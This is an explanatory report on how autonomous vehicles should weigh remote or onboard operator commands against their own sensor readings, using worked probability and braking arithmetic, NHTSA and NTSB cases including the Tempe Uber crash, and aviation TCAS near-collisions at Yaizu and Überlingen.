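# Conflicts between operator commands and onboard sensing in autonomous vehicles

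## What counts as a conflict between a command and the sensors?

An automated vehicle gets information about the road from its sensors, which measure the surroundings, and from its operators, the people authorized to give it orders, who send instructions based on what they see or know. The two sources usually agree. A conflict arises when an operator orders something that, by the vehicle's estimate, will end in a collision.

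A driverless car, for example, might stop in a side street because its software reports a person three metres ahead. An employee in a remote centre looks at the camera pictures, sees a cardboard figure outside a shop, and sends the instruction to go. If the employee is right, the car has been holding up traffic for nothing. But the employee would send the same instruction after missing a real person beside the cardboard figure, and obeying it would then injure somebody.

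SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives a milder example. A car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, a remote assistant recognises it as an empty bag, and the car proceeds on the assistant's instruction. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that an assistant's input may lead the car to ignore an object it had already detected, and so weaken its ability to avoid a collision.

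### Who gives the orders

The operator may be a driver in the seat, with a steering wheel and pedals. The operator may also be a remote assistant, who sends information or advice to a driverless vehicle while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. The ADS is the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. A controller manages a fleet or an incident and may release a stopped vehicle, order it to halt or switch it off, but does not steer it.

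Companies divide these powers differently. At Waymo, only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped robotaxi, while the other remote staff give advice, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's early 2026 inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its remote staff can take over and drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

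This section uses SAE International's six levels of automation only to establish who is driving. At Levels 0 to 2, the human is the driver, even when the car steers and brakes for long stretches. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS drives and can also bring the car to a safe stop without help, so anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system is on. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision, falls outside these levels. It acts only for a moment, and the human remains the driver.

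The dividing line is less obvious for remote staff. Shi and colleagues draw it according to where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, which works in three stages: sense, plan and act. Input that enters at the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance, and the ADS can still verify it, replan or override it. Input that goes directly to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. The operator's equipment does not determine the category, because an assistant may use a steering wheel and the software may treat a turn of it only as information that there is something to steer around.

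The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving also determines who has authority. According to *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report from Germany's federal highway research institute (BASt), in remote assistance the ADS must validate any manoeuvre the assistant suggests and makes the final decision to move off again after a safety stop. In remote driving the human makes that decision. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), however, describes a process in which the vehicle monitors the remote driver's commands as it executes them and intervenes if necessary.

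### What the orders contain

A *proceed command* is an order to move, continue or accelerate. A *stop command* is an order to brake, halt or switch the automation off. A *steering input* changes the vehicle's path and may be anything from a turn of the wheel to a line on a map. For example, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's agents can propose a path in the most complex situations, but the ADS evaluates the proposal and may still stop.

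The fourth kind of input is an answer to a factual question from the vehicle, which is easy to overlook because it isn't an order. Waymo describes questions and answers as the main way its cars and agents communicate. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of cones asks which lane they close. In another design, proposed by Feiler and Diermeyer and reviewed in the *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the operator draws a polygon around a doubtful object on the screen, and the vehicle then classifies that area as free space or as an obstacle.

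A remote operator's answer to a vehicle's question can have the same effect as a command to proceed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, but federal regulators were still investigating Waymo's handling of school buses in November, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The agent never told the car to go, but the answer removed its reason for waiting. Such errors are hard to catch with any safeguard that compares commands with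 the sensed surroundings, because a wrong answer changes the vehicle's description of those surroundings before the comparison takes place.

### From sensor readings to a time to collision

The vehicle's sensors provide data such as colour, shape and distance, not reports of collisions. Cameras record colour and shape, which helps to tell a pedestrian from a post, but a single camera does not measure distance directly. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed, but gives only a coarse outline. Lidar uses laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, each at a measured distance.

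Perception software groups these readings into objects and assigns each one a class, such as pedestrian or cyclist. It matches each object from one moment to the next to build a track, with a position, size, speed and direction. Prediction software extends the track a few seconds into the future, and planning software looks for a path that keeps clear of it. Shi and colleagues describe this chain module by module, as does *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The latter adds that some recent systems go from sensor data to driving decisions with less separation between these steps. Such a system may have no separate list of objects to compare with a command.

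The *time to collision* is the time left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

For a car moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary object 20 m away, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The speed and distance are both estimates, and the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the object will change its motion. Suppose the object is a pedestrian who has just stepped into the car's path, which is 2 m wide, and is walking across it at 1.4 m/s. If the pedestrian keeps walking, the path is clear after about 1.4 seconds and the car passes behind them. If the pedestrian stops halfway, the car hits them, even though the initial measurements are the same in both cases.

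Developers therefore attach a measure of confidence to detections, forecasts and plans. At the detection stage, the system can still report an obstacle that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed detection). The weight the sensors deserve depends on how likely each error is compared with a human mistake.

The remote operator also works from an estimate of the scene, because the video is compressed, sent over a mobile network and viewed on a screen. Waymo's agents see live camera video and a three-dimensional rendering of what the car perceives. An agent who relies on the rendering is checking the software against its own output, which is a weaker check than looking at the camera video.

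### When nobody can resolve the doubt

A vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip needs to reach what SAE International calls the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In practice, the vehicle stops in as safe a place as the situation allows, with its hazard lights on. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to reach this condition unaided. Depending on what has failed and where, the car may stop in its lane, or it may first leave the traffic lanes, as in SAE International's example of a car on a freeway.

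Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often enter this condition when the connection to the remote staff drops out or becomes too slow. Stopping is therefore the usual fallback when no human answer arrives. It is also an obvious option when the answer contradicts the sensors, as long as the car still has room to stop.

### How much time there is

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with an object 20 m ahead, and that it can brake at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

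v² ÷ 2a = 10² ÷ (2 × 7) = 7.1 m

That leaves 12.9 m before the car must start braking, which it covers in 1.29 seconds. The time to collision is 2 seconds, but more than a third of that cannot be used to make a decision.

If a remote person makes the decision, an illustrative 0.25 seconds of connection delay and 1 second of reaction time take up 1.25 seconds. That leaves 0.04 seconds, or less than half a metre of road.

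Both of those figures favour the remote person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 for those abroad, but a decision requires the picture to reach the person and the command to travel back. Motional, another developer, reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 back. With that total of 0.38 seconds instead of 0.25, braking starts too late and the car strikes the object at about 13 km/h. Speed matters even more. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) the same car needs 16.1 m to stop, so the margin shrinks to 0.26 seconds and the connection delay alone uses it up.

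An operator also has to be watching already to react within one second. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, roughly one for every 43, and they respond to requests instead of following particular cars. An agent who opens a request has to understand the scene before reacting to it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites Cummings and colleagues, who judged it unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds.

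Many conflicts therefore leave no time for the vehicle to query the operator, wait for a second look and weigh the reply. Its designers have to decide beforehand, by a fixed rule, whether the command or the sensors prevail this close to an impact. Under German law, remote staff already cannot make time-critical interventions, as *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports.

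When the car is stationary, as it was in front of the cardboard figure, the assistant has less time pressure and can study the pictures for a minute, though traffic will queue behind the car. But the pictures go out of date. If the assistant takes three seconds to decide, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has moved about four metres, and only the vehicle has the current view. All seven companies assured Senator Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous or outdated advice. The office cites the Austin school bus case as a reason for doubt. The car in that case did act on bad advice, but the advice concerned the status of the bus and the lane ahead was free, so the case doesn't show whether the car would have driven at an object in its path.

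### Why going and stopping differ

A car that obeys a wrong command to proceed drives into the object, while one that obeys a wrong command to stop usually loses some time. *Refusal* is the vehicle's decision not to carry out some or all of a command. Wrongly refusing to stop is more dangerous than wrongly refusing to proceed, because the car hits whatever the operator had seen at full speed instead of standing in the street.

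Some designs build this difference into the controls. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver stands outside a car that is parking itself and holds down a button on the key fob. The car moves only while the button is held, so if a dog runs into its path, the driver can stop the car by letting go. No comparable arrangement exists for steering inputs, because swerving and not swerving can each avoid a collision or cause one.

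Stopping usually causes only a delay, but in some places it can cause a serious collision. On a motorway, a driver approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and the same brakes as before, needs about 94 m to stop. A driver who notices the car from any closer and cannot change lanes will hit it. If the car has stopped on a level crossing, an approaching train cannot steer around it and takes far longer to stop than a road vehicle.

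Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of automated vehicles whose stops caused trouble on city streets. In one case, about ten robotaxis halted together in the traffic lanes of a San Francisco neighbourhood. In others, cars pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked a ramp, a car obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, and a car stopped suddenly with a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. Because the researchers were looking for stops that had gone wrong, we can't tell from their list how often this happens, but the reports show that a stop can harm people who are nowhere near the car.

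Where the car stops therefore matters as much as whether it stops. A vehicle that receives a stop command while crossing railway tracks should clear them first and stop a few metres late, even though it then does not fully carry out the command.

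## How much should a vehicle trust the person and how much its sensors?

Sensors and operators both make mistakes, so a vehicle whose sensor readings contradict a command has to act on estimates of how likely an obstacle is, given both the readings and the command, and how much worse a collision would be than a needless stop. The example below uses made-up figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Combining an alarm with an answer

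Suppose an obstacle blocks the path in 1% of the scenes a car encounters. The car's sensors detect 99% of obstacles and give a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. Out of 10,000 scenes, 100 contain an obstacle, and 99 of these set off an alarm. Of the 9,900 empty scenes, 198 also set off an alarm. Only 99 of the 297 alarms are real, so even with these low error rates, an alarm means a one-in-three chance of an obstacle.

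An operator now looks at the scene and answers "clear". Suppose operators give this answer in 95% of clear scenes and, wrongly, in 10% of blocked ones. They will then wave through 9.9 of the 99 real obstacles and 188.1 of the 198 false alarms. The chance that something is in the way after an alarm and a "clear" is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 188.1) = 0.05

or 5%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The same sum is easier to follow in odds. Each report multiplies the odds of an obstacle by a ratio: how often the source gives that report when the path is blocked, divided by how often it does so when the path is clear.

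(1 ÷ 99) × (0.99 ÷ 0.02) × (0.10 ÷ 0.95) = 1 ÷ 19

The alarm raises the odds almost fiftyfold, and the operator's "clear" cuts them by a factor of 9.5. Odds of 1 to 19 are a 5% chance.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of an obstacle before the alarm. A car that asks for help is often already somewhere unusual, such as a building site or an accident scene, where obstacles are more common. If 10% of such scenes contain an obstacle, the chance of one being there after the same alarm and the same "clear" is 37%.

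### The stopping rule

Let p be the chance of an obstacle after both reports. If the car goes on, it has a collision with probability p, so the average cost of going is p × C_collision. If it stops, it has stopped for nothing with probability 1 − p, so the average cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is the better choice when

p × C_collision > (1 − p) × C_stop

which rearranges to

p > C_stop ÷ (C_stop + C_collision)

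If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should move only if the chance of a collision is below 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. The remaining 5% chance is about fifty times that, so the car should refuse to move. If a collision is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, and the car should go. The decision changes when a collision is 19 times as bad, because the threshold is then 5%.

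The same figures cover all four combinations of reports:

| Sensors | Operator | Chance of an obstacle | Collision 1,000 times as costly | Collision 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "Blocked" | 90% | Stop | Stop |
| Alarm | "Clear" | 5% | Stop | Go |
| No alarm | "Blocked" | 0.19% | Stop | Go |
| No alarm | "Clear" | 0.001% | Go | Go |

When a collision would be much worse than an unnecessary stop, a warning from either source is enough to stop the car. When the difference in harm is smaller, both warnings are needed. The third row applies only to doubts about an obstacle. A controller may order a halt because of a gas leak or a police operation, and the lack of a sensor alarm is no evidence that such an order is wrong.

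At a cost ratio of 1,000, an operator's "clear" could release the car only if operators missed about one obstacle in 500 instead of one in ten. Alternatively, three operators with the original error rate could each answer "clear", which would lower the chance of an obstacle to 0.06%, but only if their errors were independent.

The cost ratio depends on what the object might be and how fast the car would hit it. A car at 5 km/h has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, so it would do less damage to a bin, but it can still kill somebody who has fallen in front of it. C_stop is much higher on a motorway than in a side street. The derivation assumes that a stop always prevents the collision and that a justified stop has zero cost.

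### When the operator shares the vehicle's blind spots

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two sources err independently. That is doubtful for a remote operator, who watches images from the vehicle's own cameras, because low sun, darkness or a dirty lens can cause errors in both the operator's judgment and the vehicle's sensing.

Suppose the lidar reports something on an unlit road, and the camera picture is so dark that operators answer "clear" in 50% of blocked scenes instead of 10%. The chance of an obstacle after an alarm and a "clear" is then

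49.5 ÷ (49.5 + 188.1) = 0.21

or 21%, and the car should stop even at a cost ratio of 10. The operator's average error rate is of little use here. The designers need the error rate in the kind of scene that produced the alarm.

Agreement between the operator and the sensors can also mislead. In the last row of the table, the chance of an obstacle is about one in 92,000. If operators miss every obstacle that the sensors miss, the chance is about one in 9,200, and the operator's "clear" adds almost no information.

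Repeated alarms from one sensor add little evidence for the same reason. If a cardboard figure looks like a person in one frame, it will probably look like a person in the next thirty. A driver in the seat provides more independent evidence than a remote assistant because the driver's eyes don't depend on the car's cameras, although fog and darkness affect eyes and cameras alike.

### Needless braking

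Real false alarms give some idea of how much harm needless braking does. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than four years investigating complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y slowed suddenly while cruise control or one of the company's driver assistance features was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars and no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers who saw nothing ahead usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but said it had not concluded that there was no defect.

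Those drivers in effect gave a proceed command against the car's automation and were right to do so. But people don't complain of needless braking when the car has braked for a real obstacle, so these cases don't show how often drivers who override the brakes are right.

Reports about automatic emergency braking (AEB), which was not at issue in the Tesla case, are more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks whose AEB may brake for objects that are not there. Of 347 reports, 24 involved a crash and one a death. The manufacturer, Daimler Trucks North America, replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph. In October 2025 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of its investigations. Three versions of the manufacturer's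 own braking system drew complaints at similar rates, while another supplier's system on the same truck models drew significantly fewer. The frequency of false activations therefore depends at least partly on design.

NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents involving the Honda CR-V and Accord that may be connected with needless emergency braking, and it had received 1,294 consumer complaints. A separate investigation, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), covers about 295,000 other Hondas. In July 2026 Honda offered new software for some of the Accords and CR-Vs, and American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributes the possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues".

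Somebody chose to file each of these reports, and many are allegations. Nobody can use them to calculate a false alarm rate like the 2% in the example, because they don't show how many empty scenes the vehicles passed without braking. They do suggest that a needless stop in moving traffic sometimes injures people, so a cost ratio of 1,000 is less plausible there than for a car standing at the kerb.

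### Chains, gates and flooded lanes

Driverless cars have also made the opposite error, a missed detection, most visibly with thin objects. A chain across a driveway fills little of a camera image, and few laser pulses hit it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes 16 collisions between the company's cars and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA cited seven of them when it questioned Waymo, and the company told the agency of nine more. According to newmobility.news' *Autonomous car specialist Waymo recalls more than 1200 vehicles* (2025), the agency's view was that the objects in the first seven were clearly visible and a competent driver should have avoided them.

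Tesla's robotaxis have made the same mistake. Two turned into car park entrances and hit metal chains, one at 6 mph in Austin in September 2025 and the other at 5 mph in Dallas in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

Some of these failures occur after the car has detected the obstacle. Waymo attributed its barrier collisions to how the software either detected the object or responded to it. A May 2026 recall concerns only the response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road may detect a lane that is possibly too flooded to cross, then slow down without stopping. Because the car already has evidence of an obstacle, better sensors would not fix this, but lowering the stopping rule's threshold might.

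A false alarm creates a conflict between the sensors and the operator's command, which gives someone a reason to check the road. If the sensors miss an obstacle, such as a chain, the car will neither request help nor flag a problem with a command to proceed. A person can then prevent the collision only if they are already watching the road. A driver in the seat may be watching, but a remote assistant responsible for dozens of cars usually is not.

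### The Tempe crash

Designers can make a system brake less often for nothing by demanding more evidence or more time before it acts, but it will then react late to some real obstacles. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 remains the best-documented example. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

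| Seconds before impact | Software's estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first presumed stationary | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
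| 0.2 | Unchanged | Gradual slowdown planned, audible alert |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | Operator turns the wheel |

The radar detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

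Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When an emergency called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a very abrupt change in braking, the system waited while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car slowed only gradually, because the designers had not provided for hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

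The worry itself was reasonable. Emergencies are rare, and rarity makes alarms unreliable. If only one scene in 10,000 contained an obstacle, an alarm from the sensors in the worked example would be right about once in 200 times. But the delay was expensive. The car covered about 19 metres during that second and hit the woman at 39 mph. Had it braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would have reached her at roughly 18 mph. (Real brakes take time to build up, so the actual gain would have been smaller.)

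The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize one braking command over another. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements with the AEB on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so 17 out of 20 is an upper estimate.

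Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

Uber's design relied on the operator as a second, independent detector to catch hazards when automatic braking was suppressed. On this trip she was looking down, towards the place where she kept her phone, from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it, so the car had no second detector during that time.

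The recordings also show a blind spot for anyone relying on video. In the footage from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, 3.6 seconds after the radar first detected her. The NTSB cautioned that visibility on the road was considerably better than one of these recordings suggests, so an attentive person in the seat could have seen her earlier than a remote operator, who would have had only the video.

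### What a remote operator sees, and when

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people remotely drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Speed and accuracy both fell as the delay grew, and the first statistically significant drop in each came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Part of the loss was sensible caution, because participants deliberately slowed down to keep the robot under control. The test statistics imply that only ten people took part, and results from a small robot may not apply to a car in traffic. Still, Motional's total delay of 380 milliseconds is longer than the delays at which performance first dropped significantly in this experiment.

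Understanding a scene takes a remote operator far longer than the signal takes to arrive. *Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert et al., 2021), a German review of the remote supervisor's job, reports that drivers who take over from an automated car need 5 to 8 seconds to perceive their surroundings and more than 20 to understand what other road users are doing. For remote operators, a 2004 study found delays of 29 to 162 seconds, depending on the problem, though better displays may have shortened these times since. Even so, an operator who answers within ten seconds may have recognised the objects in the picture but not yet understood what they are about to do.

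Drivers also react more slowly in an emergency when they have to take over from the automation. Dix and colleagues cite a study in which reaction time grew from 1 second to more than 3. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 3 seconds, before the brakes come on.

People are also poor judges of speed and distance. In a 1980 experiment, drivers' estimates of the speed of oncoming cars ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high. If a car is 42 metres away and approaching at 14 m/s, it will arrive in 3 seconds, but an observer who underestimates its speed by 50% will expect it in 6. In another study, estimates of distance differed by up to 29% depending on whether the observer sat inside a car or on a chair beside it. The review likens the chair to a desk in a control centre, although the observers looked at the real scene and not at a screen.

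The video also shows only part of the surroundings, often spread over several screens, and the operator may not hear a horn or a shout. In Houston, a Tesla remote operator trying to free a car from a dead end drove it at 2 mph into a tree stump that the company described as hidden.

Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025) found hardly any scientific publications on who is fit to drive remotely, and relied on interviews with 19 experts for their BASt study, *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*. They recommend a separate test of how well a candidate recognises relevant information on a screen, because an ordinary driver's eye test does not cover this.

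### Going along with the machine

An operator may also stop checking the automation and accept what it does. One example is the operator in Tempe, who had already completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

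This is a single case, and the person had stopped watching, which is not quite the same as looking at a machine's suggestion and wrongly agreeing with it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's management. The company rarely reviewed its recordings of operators, and it had removed the second operator from its test cars.

Remote assistants are likely to be most tempted to approve without examining the scene when the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and they only have to approve it, as the German draft law of 2021 allowed. Suppose an assistant approves 30% of proposals this way and judges the rest as well as the operator in the worked example. The assistant then approves 37% of blocked scenes and 96.5% of clear ones. After an alarm and an approval, the chance of an obstacle is 16% instead of 5%, so at a cost ratio of 10 the car should now stay put.

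This suspicion applies less to an operator who contradicts the vehicle. An assistant who responds to a reported pedestrian with "no, that's a poster" is at least not just going along with the software. A company could measure the problem by mixing recorded scenes with known obstacles into the assistants' work and counting how many they approve as clear. The measured error rate could then replace the assumed one in the worked example.

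### What each side knows better

Sensors are better than people at measuring. Radar and lidar give distance and speed many times a second, day or night, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. People are supposed to be better at recognising what an object is and what somebody intends to do.

The Tempe crash fits this division well. The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her over the next four seconds. An attentive driver who saw a person pushing a bicycle across the road would have known at once that she was likely to keep walking.

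More recent evidence partly supports the claim. The chains and the flooded lanes are examples, and so is Waymo's software recall in July 2026, made because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Most drivers would understand a row of cones and a closed lane even if they had never seen that layout before.

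But recalls record only the software's failures, not how often people would have failed in the same places, so they can't establish whether people or software do better on average. Developers can also correct a weakness once they know about it. For example, Waymo reported that its November 2024 software made collisions with chains and gates significantly less likely. The human advantage is therefore most credible for unfamiliar objects and arrangements, and it may disappear for any particular one once developers update the software.

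The person's advantage also shrinks when they are looking at a screen. The Waymo agent in the Austin case wrongly told the car that a school bus had no active signals, though people are supposed to be good at answering that kind of question. When NHTSA remarked that the chains and gates were clearly visible, it was comparing the software with a competent driver on the spot, not with a remote assistant looking at compressed video, in which a thin chain may be hard to make out.

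How much weight the car gives an operator's answer should therefore depend on what the disagreement is about. With the cardboard figure outside the shop, the assistant and the sensors both detect something standing three metres ahead. The only question is what it is, and a clear picture gives the assistant good grounds for an answer. If the lidar reports an object and the assistant sees an empty street, the question is whether anything is there. The assistant's "clear" is then much weaker evidence, particularly at night, and the car should not rely on it to proceed.

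## What has aviation learned about who should have the last word?

Airline pilots have faced this kind of disagreement for decades. An air traffic controller using ground radar may order a crew to descend while equipment in the aircraft signals them to climb, and the crew has a few seconds to choose. After two accidents in 2001 and 2002, aviation regulators decided that crews should follow the equipment. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their software repeatedly overrode pilots who were right.

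### How two aircraft arrange to miss each other

The airborne collision avoidance system, which pilots usually call TCAS, relies on transponders, radios that answer an incoming signal with the aircraft's altitude. About once a second, TCAS sends a signal and receives replies from aircraft up to about 14 nautical miles (26 km) away. It calculates the distance from the delay of each reply and the closing speed from successive replies. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest, much as a car's software calculates a time to collision.

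ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency to its member states, describes two stages of warning. The first, a traffic advisory, is a spoken "traffic, traffic" between 48 and 15 seconds before the closest approach, and it only draws the crew's attention to the other aircraft. The second, a *resolution advisory*, comes between 35 and 15 seconds beforehand and is an instruction to climb or descend, typically at 1,500 feet per minute. Both warnings come earlier at high altitude. The system never issues instructions to turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough.

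If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The first unit to select a direction transmits its choice, and the other selects the opposite. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number switches.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from meeting. The standard allows pilots 5 seconds to react, and the aircraft needs about 3 more to reach the full rate of 25 feet per second. If both crews obey, the gap when they pass is

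2 × (3 × 12.5 + 27 × 25) = 1,425 feet

or about 430 metres. (The real gap is often smaller, because the system relaxes its advisories once the aircraft are far enough apart.) If one crew obeys and the other stays level, the gap is half as large. If both descend at the same rate, there is no gap at all.

A crew that ignores an advisory from its collision-avoidance system also endangers the other aircraft. ICAO's training material warns that the other aircraft's system then has fewer manoeuvres available and protects that aircraft less well than if the first aircraft had no such system.

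TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. It gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and warnings of terrain or sudden wind changes take precedence over it.

### Yaizu, January 2001

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard was climbing out of Tokyo towards Naha. Another Japan Airlines plane, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was cruising towards Tokyo at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller working under a supervisor had cleared the 747 to climb to 39,000 feet, and both controllers then forgot about the DC-10, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission.

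At 15:54:15 a conflict alert appeared on the controllers' radar display, and within four seconds both crews received traffic advisories. At 15:54:27 the trainee ordered the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. The commission found that the trainee had mixed up the two aircraft. A safety bulletin from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, describes what is evidently the same event and says that the controller meant the order for the DC-10 (Law, 2002). An order for the DC-10 to descend would have matched the advisory that its crew was about to hear.

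The 747's captain switched off the autopilot and reduced thrust. At 15:54:34 the DC-10's system issued a command to descend, and a second later the 747's system issued a command to climb. The 747 crew was reading back the controller's order at that moment, and "climb, climb, climb" is audible on the recording of the transmission. The captain kept to the descent. Both aircraft began to lose altitude at 15:54:43.

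The controllers' next orders did not help. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn right and got no reply. The supervisor broke in and ordered flight 957 to descend, but no such flight was in the area. At 15:55:02 the supervisor told the 747 to climb, which matched the advisory, but the crew did not respond. Four seconds later, the 747's system instructed the crew to climb faster, but the captain was lowering the nose further to pass under the DC-10. The DC-10's pilots saw the 747 descending and pulled up, and the aircraft passed each other at about 15:55:11.

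ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) puts the vertical separation at about 130 feet, roughly twice the height of a 747, though the captain had estimated 10 metres (about 33 feet). The last-second manoeuvre threw people around the 747's cabin, injuring 100, nine of them seriously, and drove a drinks cart through the ceiling.

The captain gave several reasons for continuing to descend. He assumed that the controller knew the whole traffic situation. He could see the DC-10 and judged that he could pass below it. He had already reduced thrust and feared that the aircraft would stall if he pulled the nose up.

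The investigators' findings undermine the second reason. They considered it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's motion by eye at that speed and altitude until the aircraft is very close. They also calculated that, if the crew had followed the first advisory, the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest approach, about 2,000 feet above where the aircraft actually met.

The bulletin describes the controller's order and the advisories as simultaneous, but the commission's timeline puts the start of the order eight seconds before the 747's advisory. The captain remembered the traffic advisory coming after he had begun to descend, but the recordings put it before the order. The sequence matters because the captain had already begun one manoeuvre when the equipment issued an advisory for the opposite one.

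### Überlingen, July 2002

Seventeen months later, the same conflict ended in a collision over southern Germany. A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on the night of 1 July 2002, under the control of Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence in UTC:

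| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | | Advisory to climb, as the pilot pushes the nose down | Advisory to descend, which the pilot follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
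| 21:35:10 | | Descending | Advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to climb faster | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

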